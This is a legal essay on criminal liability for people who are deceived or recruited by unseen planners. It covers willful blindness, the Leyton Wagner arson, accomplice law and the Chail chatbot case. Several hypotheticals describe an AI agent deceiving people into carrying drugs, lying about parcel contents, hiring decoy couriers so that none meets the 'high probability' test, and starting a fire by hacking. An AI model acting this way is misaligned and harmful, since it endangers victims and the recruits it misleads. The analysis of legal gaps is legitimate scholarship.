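A lie about the consequences usually helps the recruit less. Suppose a planner gives someone a gun, says it is loaded with blanks, and asks him to fire it to frighten a man they both know has a serious heart condition. The bullets are live, and the man is shot dead. The recruit is not guilty of murder, since he didn't mean to kill or seriously injure anyone, but under English law he would be guilty of manslaughter because what he knowingly did was unlawful and dangerous. The planner can be guilty of murder. The Court of Appeal once held that a planner in this position could be convicted only of the recruit's lesser offense,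 but the House of Lords disapproved that rule in *R v Howe* (1987). Doan's plea would fit a recruit deceived in this way who meant to cause some injury but had no idea how serious it would be.

A planner can also tell the truth about the act and its consequences but lie about the facts that would justify it. If the planner falsely tells a recruit that a man is about to stab a child, and the recruit knocks the man down, the recruit knows he is hitting someone and intends to. His defense is a *justification*, which makes an act permissible rather than merely excusing the person who did it.

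The leading English case on mistakes of this kind is *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983). A man named Mason saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and knocked him down. Williams had not seen the robbery and thought Mason was attacking the youth. Mason falsely claimed to be a police officer but could not produce a warrant card. They struggled, and Williams punched Mason. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake had to be reasonable, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that an honest mistake was enough. A defendant may use only as much force as would be reasonable if the facts were as he believed. Nobody had tricked Williams, but the same rule would protect a recruit who believed a planner's lie. Beliefs that come from delusion raise separate problems.

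The Model Penal Code starts from a similar position. Under section 3.04, a person may use force if he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against unlawful force "on the present occasion", and a neighboring section extends this to protecting others. But if he was reckless or negligent in forming that belief, section 3.09 denies him the justification for offenses that require only recklessness or negligence. A recruit who killed someone because he carelessly believed a false warning would not be guilty of murder, but he could be guilty of negligent homicide. Many American states are stricter and require the belief to be reasonable, as New York's highest court held for that state in *People v. Goetz* (1986). In those states, the recruit might have no justification defense even to a murder charge.

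Some lies would not give a deceived recruit a defence in any jurisdiction. Killing to protect oneself or others is justified only against an immediate threat, so believing that the victim is planning an attack next month isn't enough. A recruit who kills because a planner has convinced him that the victim deserves to die has no justification.

### When the deceiver is an AI

These rules don't depend on who told the lie. If an AI had hired Doan for a prank show and told her where to collect the liquid, her guilt or innocence of murder would have been the same.

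Anyone who used the AI to arrange the killing is still guilty. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's model, in which the AI is the innocent agent and its programmer or user is the offender. Here the innocent agent is a human whom the AI has deceived, but the user's position is much the same, because the user is using the AI's lies to kill, as they might use a forged letter.

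If no person wanted the killing, neither section 2.06(2)(a) nor the Australian test makes anyone guilty of murder, because an AI is not a legal person. Offenses of recklessness or negligence may cover some of these cases. A developer who released a system knowing that it was likely to trick people into killing might be guilty of manslaughter. But prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk and caused the death, which could be difficult if the AI had devised the deception by itself.

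In practice, the result in Kuala Lumpur was similar, since no court convicted anyone of murder. But the women's lawyers could at least argue that the real killers were four identifiable men, whom a court could try if they were caught. A recruit deceived by an AI might have one advantage over Doan, because the AI's instructions could survive in a company's records. Her lawyers had to rely on a friend's memory of what Li had said, and a full transcript would have been much better evidence, whichever side it supported.

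The judges who convicted Saunders did not want the child's death to go unpunished, and they had a guilty man to punish for it. If an AI had taken his place, his wife would have been the only person left to prosecute for giving the child the apple, and a prosecutor who wanted a conviction would have had to challenge her claim that she didn't know about the poison.

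## United States v. Jewell and people who avoid finding out

The two women in Kuala Lumpur said that somebody had lied to them about the liquid. A recruit can also stay ignorant without being lied to, by deliberately avoiding learning what the job involves. In the leading American case, United States v. Jewell, a man in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and his friend, then offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border into the United States. The friend refused because "it didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, although he thought there was probably something illegal in the car.

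Jewell looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found no drugs. He noticed a secret compartment, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but didn't try to open it. He concluded that the people at the border wouldn't find anything either.

Federal law makes it a crime to import or possess drugs "knowingly", and Jewell testified that he hadn't known about the marijuana. The jury might have thought he was lying, but the trial judge told them they could convict him even if he was "not actually aware" of the marijuana, provided his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

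The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't certain of. Browning also worried that many drug couriers can truthfully say they never confirmed what they were carrying, and that traffickers "would make the most of it" if that were a defense.

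Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He thought the jury instruction had three faults. First, it didn't require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide not to look inside until he gets home, but he is entirely innocent even if it contains drugs. Second, the instruction didn't tell jurors that they must acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs. Third, it allowed them to convict him even if they thought he was ignorant, although the statute required knowledge.

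Kennedy accepted that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell. The evidence was strong, since Jewell had worked out whether border officers would find anything in the car, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought it was empty.

### The two-part test

The Ninth Circuit returned to the rule 31 years later. Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when Border Patrol agents smelled strong perfume and found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. Heredia had noticed a detergent smell before she set out. When she asked about it, her aunt said she had spilled fabric softener, but Heredia didn't believe her. Heredia's mother, who was in the car, was nervous and had a lot of cash despite having no job. Heredia admitted that she had suspected drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint,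 and that by then it was too dangerous to stop.

Writing for the majority in *United States v. Heredia*, Kozinski (2007) upheld Heredia's conviction and held that the instruction needs two parts, suspicion and deliberate avoidance. The jury had heard about "high probability" and actual belief, which dealt with Kennedy's first two objections. The majority refused to add a third requirement, that Heredia had stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught. In its view, a driver who fails to check because of coercion or an emergency hasn't *deliberately* avoided the truth, so she doesn't need the third requirement to protect her.

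Judge Kleinfeld agreed with the result but thought that the majority had created a duty to investigate other people. He noted that FedEx knows some of its packages contain drugs and doesn't open them. He also argued that a son who suspects his mother has marijuana in her suitcase shouldn't have to search her clothes before giving her a ride. The majority didn't discuss the suitcase, but it replied to the FedEx example that a few packages with drugs among thousands don't make it highly probable that any particular one contains them.

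The Supreme Court adopted a general version of the test in 2011, in a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a French firm's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied the design. He found nothing, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company. FindLaw reproduces the opinion, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which sets out two requirements for willful blindness:

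1. The defendant personally thinks it highly probable that the fact in question is true.
2. The defendant takes "deliberate actions" so as not to find out.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court said that "deliberately indifferent" and "known risk" were both too lenient, but found that the evidence met the stricter standard. Kennedy, now the only dissenter, repeated that willful blindness is not knowledge. He also complained that the Court seemed to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without having heard from criminal defense lawyers.

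Both parts of the test are imprecise. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) reviewed hundreds of recent cases and found that courts almost never define "high probability". The phrase comes from the Model Penal Code, and Simons thinks its drafters meant more than 50%. Courts also disagree about whether failing to ask satisfies the second part. *Global-Tech* refers to "active efforts", but five years later the Ninth Circuit (2016) accepted a failure to inquire in an unpublished decision. In that case, strangers had offered a man $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, and he had ridden in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight. A witness said people in the van were talking about how to unload marijuana. If he heard them, the simpler conclusion is that he knew what the cargo was.

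### The English approach

The doctrine began in England in the nineteenth century. *Knowledge by any other name* (Child, 2021) illustrates it with someone who buys a new laptop very cheaply from a friend with a history of trading in stolen goods, and doesn't ask where it came from. Child names *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading authority. In that case, the House of Lords accepted that a court may find knowledge where a defendant suspected the truth but didn't ask because he didn't want his suspicion confirmed. English courts therefore look at why the defendant didn't ask, which the *Heredia* majority thought unnecessary, but they don't require an active step to avoid finding out.

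English prosecutors seldom need the doctrine in drug possession cases. Under section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, a person who says they didn't know they had a controlled drug has a defense only if they neither suspected it nor had reason to. Jewell's own account would probably have failed that test.

### Whether avoidance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that avoiding the truth is as culpable as knowing it. Sarch, a legal philosopher, calls this the "equal culpability thesis" in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) and observes that courts often invoke but rarely examine it. The argument starts from *recklessness*, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. A courier who thinks there is some chance that he is carrying drugs is normally less culpable than one who is sure. But if he refuses to check so that he can deny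 everything later, his bad motive makes him equally culpable. Simons calls this "recklessness plus". A related argument for equal culpability is that he would probably have carried the drugs even if he had known.

Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, found only one explicit defense of the thesis, the argument that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that an act was illegal. They replied that this proves only that the courier is dishonest, and that dishonest people aren't all equally culpable. They also pointed out that the people who can stay ignorant usually have small roles. The organizer of a smuggling operation has to know what is in the suitcase, but the courier doesn't. A courier who plays a minor part for a fixed fee may well deserve less blame than the organizer.

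Their other objection applies even if the two are equally culpable. Someone who shoots at a person and misses may be just as wicked as someone who kills, but no court would convict him of murder, because the statute requires a death. By the same reasoning, if a statute requires knowledge, a court shouldn't convict a person who doesn't know. Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, also argues that judges who accept a lesser mental state are taking over the legislature's job. This seems right for couriers who really don't know, though many people convicted under the doctrine probably did know in the ordinary sense.

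Some people also have good reasons for not asking. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes criminal defense lawyers who rarely ask clients whether they did it, to preserve deniability. Kennedy cited Luban in *Global-Tech* when he suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that the lawyer's ignorance is justified, unlike a drug courier's.

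Sarch responds by limiting the thesis. Webster's *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law* summarizes his view as being that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if they are sufficiently to blame for failing in a duty to inform themselves. Child objects that this could turn a great deal of reckless offending into knowing offending. Suppose a man plans to burn down a building and isn't sure whether anyone is inside. It can never be reasonable for him to go ahead without checking, so Child asks whether the law must treat him as knowing that it is occupied unless he searches every room. Sarch accepts part of this consequence, arguing in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that courts committed to equal culpability should let some reckless ignorance count as knowledge too.

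The objection is also a problem for judges who treat not asking as avoidance. Almost every reckless courier has failed to ask, so these judges can distinguish him from a knowing one only by how likely he thought it was that he was carrying drugs. Courts don't say how likely that has to be.

Browning's practical argument is stronger than the moral one. Without a rule of this kind, a planner could give recruits a legal defense by telling them nothing. Couriers may not pay attention to such rules, but that is a separate question.

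### Five warning signs in a parcel job

Suppose an AI agent hires a tasker to collect a sealed parcel from a locker and take it to another city. The parcel contains cocaine, and American prosecutors charge him with knowingly possessing it. It doesn't matter that the AI is not a legal person, because he possessed the drugs himself. If he didn't know about them, prosecutors must show that he thought it highly probable that the parcel contained drugs and that he deliberately avoided finding out.

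The job pays $500, which is a lot for a bus ride, but a customer might pay that much to get a forgotten passport to someone before a flight. High pay is some evidence that he suspected a crime, but weak evidence that he suspected drugs. Low pay wouldn't clear him, since many of the suspicious listings on RentAHuman offered very little pay.

The listing names no client, but this is weak evidence of willful blindness, because people who do errands through a platform often don't know who the customer is. Simons describes *United States v. Macias* (2015), in which a man smuggled cash from the United States to Mexico. Another federal appeals court held that he had no need to know where the money came from, so his failure to ask didn't make him willfully blind to a drug operation.

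The AI then tells him to say, if anyone asks, that the parcel is a birthday present for his sister. Honest customers rarely need couriers to lie, so he now has good reason to think something is illegal. If the lie is meant for police officers with a sniffer dog, drugs are the obvious explanation. But telling the lie is not avoidance, because it hides the truth from other people rather than from him.

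Next, the AI asks him to rent the locker in his own name, which suggests that the customer wants any investigation to lead to him. If the AI had asked him to open a bank account and hand over the password, prosecutors might not need to rely on willful blindness, because he would know that he was deceiving the bank about who would use the account, and that could itself be fraud. In England, he could also be guilty of money laundering if he merely suspected that criminal money was passing through the account.

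Finally, he asks what is in the parcel and the AI refuses to tell him. Husak and Callender imagine a tourist who accepts $100 to carry a stranger's suitcase after being told "You have no need to know", which they call a paradigm of willful ignorance. The refusal makes it more likely that the parcel contains drugs, but by asking, the tasker tried to learn the truth rather than avoid it. On a strict reading of *Global-Tech*, if he carries on, he is only reckless, although a Ninth Circuit judge might well leave the question to a jury.

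All five signs bear on what he believed. Avoidance requires an act or, in some courts, a decision not to ask. He might tell the AI to leave the contents out of its messages, or delete a packing list without reading it. He could also have his own AI assistant accept jobs and pass on only the addresses, much as Pentalpha kept the important fact from its lawyer. Belief and avoidance need separate proof. When a driver admitted that "of course" he suspected he was transporting drugs, the Ninth Circuit (2018) held that this satisfied the belief requirement and then looked for other evidence of avoidance.

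### A general fear of AI

A tasker who worries that "an AI might be up to something", but has no particular crime in mind, doesn't meet the test. The test concerns a specific fact that the offense requires, which here is that the parcel contains a controlled drug. He needn't know which drug it is. A general distrust of AI agents is like FedEx's knowledge that some packages contain drugs, and it doesn't make drugs highly probable in this one.

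Jewell's suspicion was vague too, since he thought only that there was "probably something illegal" in the car. But the man who hired him had just offered to sell him marijuana, so he could fairly easily guess what it was. An AI that hires strangers for many kinds of errands gives them far fewer clues. A tasker who thinks a parcel might hold drugs, stolen phones, forged documents or something harmless may not think any one of these highly probable.

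A planner could exploit this by spreading the risk. Husak and Callender imagine three tourists who each agree to carry a suitcase, knowing that two of the three suitcases are empty. Each thinks his own is probably harmless. Husak and Callender would call all three willfully ignorant, but if "high probability" means more than 50%, none of them meets the first part of the test. An AI could hire ten couriers, tell them truthfully that nine of the parcels are decoys, and leave each with a 10% chance of carrying the drugs.

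### When the AI gives a false answer

If, instead of refusing, the AI replies that the parcel contains printer parts, adding a model number and an apology for the secrecy, a tasker who believes it isn't willfully blind. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant "actually believed" that there were no drugs, or was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish". Not every court includes this exception, and Simons doubts that it makes sense, because a person who thinks drugs are 70% likely can hardly also believe there are none. The exception rarely matters in a case like this one, because a tasker who is convinced by the answer no longer thinks drugs are highly probable, so the first part of the test already fails.

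Asking the question doesn't protect him if he doesn't believe the answer. Heredia asked about the smell and was told it came from fabric softener, but the court said the jury could find that this explanation had made her suspicious. A fluent, detailed reply from an AI is easier to believe than that story, and the chat log would record exactly what the AI told him. It might also contain a message from him like "just say it's legal so I'm covered", which would suggest that he wanted an excuse.

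He might instead describe the job to a different chatbot and ask whether it sounds safe. That is a sensible precaution if he mentions the $500, the birthday present and the refusal to explain. If he deliberately leaves them out and the chatbot reassures him, its answer protects him about as little as the lawyer's letter protected Pentalpha.

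## The London warehouse arson and willing recruits of an unseen planner

The men who set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, East London, after 11:30 pm on March 20, 2024, knew they were committing a crime, but they didn't know who wanted the building burned. Jakeem Rose splashed petrol around the building and lit it while Nii Mensah filmed him on a phone. The warehouse held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine, and the order came from the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor that Britain had banned as a terrorist organization six months earlier.

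The sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) describe how the job reached the men. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, who dealt drugs from his parents' home in Leicester, joined a Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram. He was soon in touch with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions". Earl passed the warehouse job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves passed it to his friend Mensah, who brought in Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. Mensah live-streamed the fire to Earl.

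Sixty firefighters attended, and people in flats a few meters away had to leave. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000 for the job, though there is no evidence that he received it. Reeves said he was due £8,000, and Earl told a psychiatrist that he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Earl's contacts thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl then began planning to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident, but the police arrested him on April 10.

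| Person | Part in the arson | Knew of the Russian link? | Plea or verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Commissioned it | Yes | Pleaded guilty to aggravated arson, preparing the Mayfair attacks, and drug and money offenses | 17 years in custody, then 6 of supervised release |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Only afterward | Pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to agreeing to take a foreign intelligence service's money | 10 years, plus 3 for the money |
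| Mensah | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | Only afterward | Admitted simple arson; jury convicted him of aggravated arson | 10 years |
| Rose | Lit the fire | Not at the time | Admitted simple arson; jury convicted him of aggravated arson | 9 years, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Asmena | Found the driver and waited in the car | Not at the time | Jury convicted him of aggravated arson | 8 years |
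| Driver | Drove the others there and back | No finding | Acquitted | None |
| Ashton Evans | None, but knew of the plan from Earl | Yes | Convicted of failing to report terrorism; pleaded guilty to a drug offense | 7 years, plus 3 for drugs |

The arson was "aggravated" because the men were reckless about endangering life. Nobody from Wagner stood trial. Earl and Reeves were the first two people convicted under the National Security Act 2023, according to *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, a note from the barristers' chambers 6KBW.

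### Not knowing whom the crime is for

England's prosecution service, the CPS, accepted that Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know they were working for Wagner. Their ignorance was no defense to arson. The judge, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, said, "Motive is not an ingredient of aggravated arson."

Under section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020, a judge must treat an offense as more serious if it has a terrorist connection. Defense lawyers argued that this should count only against Earl, the one man who knew the purpose of the fire. The judge disagreed. She compared the recruits to a burglar paid to steal a locked case from a cloakroom, who doesn't know or care what it holds. If the case turns out to contain medicine for a gravely ill person, she reasoned, his crime is worse than if it had held someone's lunch, because he took that risk when he took the job. But she also held that a recruit's ignorance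 reduces how much the terrorist connection counts against him, and in these cases she gave the connection only "moderate" weight.

Parliament chose a different rule for links to foreign states. Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person's conduct can meet the *foreign power condition* in two ways. Hall (2025), in *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, an official review of the Act, calls them "tasked" and "untasked":

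- **Tasked:** the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it from other things they know. The link can be indirect, and it is enough that a foreign power instigated or paid for the conduct.
- **Untasked:** the person intends to benefit a foreign power. The foreign power need not be aware of it, and prosecutors need not show which one the person had in mind.

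The condition is an element of several offenses, including sabotage, and a court must treat any other crime that meets it as more serious. Earl's arson met it, but prosecutors didn't suggest that the other men's crimes did, and they accepted that those men had learned the purpose of the fire only afterward.

Both versions address hidden planners. Hall points out that it is hard to prove which state was behind a covert request, and that some recruits are misled about which country they are helping. The untasked version avoids that problem by looking only at the recruit's intention. The tasked version requires a real link to a state, but it can cover a recruit who never suspected that link. That goes further than willful blindness, which requires a person to suspect the truth and avoid confirming it.

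Hall worries about naive people, such as someone who buys binoculars for a business contact to use for birdwatching near a military airfield and doesn't suspect a foreign link. The government added the words about other things the person knows to protect people like this, but Hall thinks that "reasonably" still lets a court convict them for what they should have realized. He suggests that Parliament may need to remove the word or add a defense for people who did not suspect. This objection is strongest where the rest of the conduct is lawful. The foreign link may be all that makes buying the binoculars a crime, whereas the Leyton recruits already knew they were burning down someone's building.

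The condition would be of limited use against an AI planner. The Act's list of foreign powers covers governments, their agencies, governing parties and authorities that run a territory. If a state were using the AI, a recruit could still be acting on that state's behalf. If the AI had only pretended to be Wagner, a recruit who wanted to help Russia would meet the version of the condition that doesn't require tasking, but one who only wanted the money wouldn't meet either version.

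Parliament has since widened the law. The law firm briefing *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, from Baker McKenzie, describes a new power to designate bodies involved in state threats, and new offenses of supporting them or taking a material benefit from them. The government's announcement, *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations*, gives organized crime groups as an example of a proxy and mentions sentences of up to 14 years. But the new offenses still apply only if a designated body is behind the job.

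### What an accomplice must intend

Only Rose lit the fire. Asmena stayed in the car, Reeves never went to the scene, and Earl watched from a distance. English law could still treat the other three as accomplices.

The modern English test for accomplice liability comes from *R v Jogee*. Jogee stood outside a house with a bottle, shouting encouragement, while his friend Hirsi stabbed a man to death inside. The trial judge told jurors they could convict Jogee of murder if he had realized that Hirsi might use a knife with intent to cause really serious harm. Hughes and Toulson (2016), writing for the UK Supreme Court, held that this was wrong. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. If the crime requires a particular intent, he must also intend to help the other person act with that intent. The Law Society of Scotland's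 *Supreme Court restates English joint enterprise law* explains that foresight is only evidence of such an intention, though sometimes strong evidence.

Under this test, prosecutors don't have to show that the help made any difference, that the helper and the offender had agreed on anything, or that the helper wanted the crime to happen. Hughes and Toulson suggest that an arms supplier might be guilty even if he has no particular wish for the buyer to commit the offense.

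The leading American case also involved a weapon. At a small marijuana deal in Utah, a buyer ran off with the drugs and one of the sellers' group fired at him. It was unclear whether Rosemond or a companion had fired, so prosecutors argued that if Rosemond hadn't, he had aided the man who did. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) held for the US Supreme Court that to be guilty of aiding, he must have taken an active part in the drug deal "with advance knowledge that a confederate would use or carry a gun". The person has to know this early enough to walk away. SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States* records that the Court voted seven to two to set aside the decision against him because the trial judge hadn't explained the need for advance knowledge.

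A planner who reveals each step only at the last moment could therefore leave American recruits with a defense to the worst part of the crime, though jurors may infer a great deal from a recruit's staying. Kagan also left open the case of a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer plans but doesn't care. A tasker who does one small job for a fee is in a similar position. A tasker who takes an active part with full knowledge of the crime will find it much harder to deny intending it.

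### An AI in place of the handlers

Suppose nobody at Wagner had wanted the fire, and an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions had sent every message from Privet Bot and Earl.

Rose would still be guilty of aggravated arson as the principal offender, because he lit the fire himself and was reckless about the people nearby. His sentence might be slightly shorter, because the terrorist connection rested on the political aims of those who commissioned the fire, and a court might not find such aims in an AI.

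Mensah, Asmena and Reeves would be guilty too, because they knowingly helped or encouraged Rose, who is a person and committed an offense. Even in the real case, Reeves never met the planner. An AI could recruit a whole team, and everyone who knew about the arson and meant to help would be an accomplice to whichever member set the fire.

### When the AI completes the crime

The difficulty begins if no human starts the fire. Suppose the warehouse charges its forklift batteries through a computer system, and the AI has found a way to overheat them. It tells one man the whole plan and pays him to sit in a café across the road and report when the night guard leaves. After he reports that the guard has left, the AI starts the fire.

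The lookout, like the driver who rented the locker, would be an accomplice if a human hacker had done the rest. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 applies to anyone who helps with "the commission of any indictable offence", but nobody seems to have committed one here.

Two English cases about vehicles show how much of an offense must occur before someone can be convicted of aiding it. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signal and hit two pedestrians. The magistrates dismissed a charge of careless driving against the driver because he had reasonably relied on the signal, but convicted the conductor of aiding him. The High Court quashed the conductor's conviction because there had been no careless driving for him to aid.

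In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker onto the road in a tractor with a dangerous trailer hitch. The trailer came loose and hit a car, killing someone inside. A jury acquitted the worker of causing death by reckless driving because he didn't know about the hitch. The Court of Appeal still upheld the employer's conviction for procuring the offense. It distinguished the bus case because the worker had performed the forbidden act and lacked only the guilty mind.

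A prosecutor would say that the battery fire is like the tractor in *Millward*, since the warehouse burned and only the AI's mens rea is missing. The defense would reply that the Criminal Damage Act 1971 forbids something "a person" does, so a fire that no person started is no more the act of arson than one started by lightning. The defense seems to have the better argument. The defendant in *Millward* had also brought the act about, which the lookout did not do, and if anyone was procured, it was the lookout, by the AI.

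It would be odd to treat the lookout instead as a principal offender who used the AI as a tool, since the AI hired him and he didn't set it on anyone. A man who sets his dog on a neighbor, by contrast, commits the assault himself.

The argument is much stronger against a recruit who does more. If the AI can't reach the charging system until someone plugs a small radio device into it, and a second man does this knowing what will follow, he has helped to cause the fire in the ordinary sense. Normally the law would blame the next person in the chain instead. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for a friend, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy hadn't caused the death, because the friend had made a free and informed choice. The rule protects suppliers because the law treats adults as responsible for their own decisions. An AI isn't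 a person, so a court could well decide that its "choice" doesn't break the chain of causation. The man with the device would then be guilty of arson as a principal offender.

If so, the AI's lack of legal personhood helps the lookout answer the charge of complicity but removes the best defense of the man who plugged in the device. The question is still open, and a judge might find that the AI's decision was independent enough to break the chain of causation.

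American federal law is slightly more useful to prosecutors. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be an offense had he or someone else done it directly. The text doesn't say that a person has to do the act, but the defendant must have caused it, which again describes the man with the device better than the lookout.

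Causation is also a basis for liability only in crimes that depend on a result, such as arson and murder. Burglary requires entering a building, and someone who helps a machine break in has not entered one. By the same reasoning, the driver who rents a locker for jewels that an AI has diverted isn't a thief. He becomes one when he opens the locker and dishonestly takes the case of jewels for himself, because they still belong to the dealer.

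### Conspiring with a machine

A conspiracy charge against the lookout would fail in federal court, even though the lookout agreed to a plan, because at least two people must really agree. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this *bilateral* rule in *Sears v. United States* (1965), holding that a person cannot conspire with a government informer who secretly means to frustrate the crime. Software is even less likely than an informer to count as the second party.

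Many states instead follow the Model Penal Code's *unilateral* rule. Under section 5.03, the defendant's own agreement is enough, even if the other party was an undercover officer or someone no court could convict. The reason is that a person who commits himself to a crime is dangerous whatever the other party actually intended. That reason applies equally to the lookout, but the section requires him to agree with "such other person or persons", and an AI is not a person.

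Section 1 of the English Criminal Law Act 1977 similarly requires a person to agree with "any other person or persons," and the agreed conduct must also involve an offense by at least one party to the agreement. So even if the AI had hired two lookouts who agreed with each other to help, they would not be conspiring to commit arson on the usual reading, because neither was going to start the fire. A recruit who mistook the AI for a human would not be guilty of attempted conspiracy, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 excludes it.

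None of this would have helped the Leyton recruits. Mensah, Rose and Asmena drove to the warehouse together and stopped for petrol on the way, so prosecutors would have had little trouble showing an agreement between people.

### Offenses of helping

A helper can also commit an *inchoate* offense, meaning one that is complete even if the planned crime never happens. The Serious Crime Act 2007 created three of these in England:

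- **Section 44:** doing an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offense, with the intention of doing so.
- **Section 45:** doing such an act in the belief that the offense will be committed and that the act will help.
- **Section 46:** doing such an act in the belief that one or more of several offenses will be committed, without having to know which.

Section 45 seems to fit a lookout who wants his fee and doesn't care whether the warehouse burns. Under section 49, he can be liable even if nobody has committed arson. The maximum penalty is generally the same as for the offense the person assisted.

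The lookout's lawyers would reply that his act wasn't *capable* of assisting an offense, because nothing the AI did could ever have been one. Section 47 partly answers this argument. Prosecutors need only show that he believed he was helping with an act that would amount to the offense. If the offense requires a guilty mind, they can rely on his, by showing that he would have had the necessary fault if he had done the act himself. If the lookout had set fire to the warehouse, knowing what he knew, he would plainly have committed arson.

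That provision fits a case like *Cogan and Leak*, where the man who performed the act may have lacked mens rea. Applying it to an AI would go further, because section 47 makes up for a perpetrator's missing guilty mind but has no provision for a perpetrator who isn't a person. Judges also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Even so, this is probably the best charge against the lookout in England, and a judge who wanted to convict him would not have to stretch the wording very far.

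Prosecutors have fewer options in the United States. Federal law has no general offense of facilitating a crime. New York has one, which covers someone who believes he is probably aiding "a person who intends to commit a crime" and who does help that person commit a felony. It is no defense that the person helped was legally irresponsible or lacked the required state of mind. But New York's penal code defines a person as a human being or, where appropriate, a body such as a company or a government. An AI is neither, so the lookout is not guilty. The facilitation laws of Arizona and Kentucky also refer to "another person".

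Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, someone who tries to help another person commit a crime can be guilty of attempting it even if the other person never does. Courts applying that section judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, so a lookout who mistook the AI for a human arsonist could be guilty of attempted arson. A lookout who knew it was a machine would have a stronger defense.

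### How much of a gap is left

A willing recruit escapes all these charges only in unusual circumstances. The AI must be acting for no human user and must complete the harm itself. The recruit's own contribution must be lawful and too minor to count as a cause, and no other recruit can have committed the offense he helped with. Even then, section 45 might apply in England. The lookout meets these conditions. The man with the radio device probably doesn't, since tampering with the charging system is likely to be a computer offense. The people an AI has most reason to hire don't meet them either, because they do physical things that it can't, such as pouring petrol.

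Problems of proof could widen the gap in practice. Hughes and Toulson say that prosecutors need not show whether a defendant was the principal offender or an accomplice, so long as he was one or the other. American prosecutors can convict an accomplice even after a jury has acquitted the principal offender, but they must still prove that somebody committed the crime. If an unseen planner might have been an AI acting alone, a lookout can raise that possibility even when a human user gave the order, and the messages that would show who gave it may be gone. Earl communicated through an app that lets either side delete an encrypted chat for both, and the police never recovered much of what he and Evans wrote to each other.

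## R v Chail, a companion chatbot and a mentally ill defendant

Jaswant Singh Chail made his own plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Nobody paid him or gave him orders, unlike the men who burned the warehouse in Leyton, who were carrying out someone else's plan for money. For three weeks before the attempt, he discussed it with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend and came to believe might be an angel. He wasn't strictly a recruit, but an AI that can encourage someone like him could also encourage a recruit who is losing touch with reality.

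Police arrested Chail at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, an offense under the Treason Act 1842, and to having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. After six days of psychiatric evidence, the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a hospital (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

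### From Amritsar to Windsor

Chail told a psychiatrist that a family trip to Amritsar in 2018 had made him angry about the massacre there in 1919, when troops under a British general killed hundreds of unarmed people. In early 2021 he decided to avenge it by killing the Queen. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and started an application to the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas". Sandringham was the Queen's country house in Norfolk. He tried to get a gun on the dark web, and on November 9 he bought a crossbow.

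Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on December 2. He called his companion Sarai, and by Christmas they had exchanged more than 6,000 messages, according to Newsio (2023).

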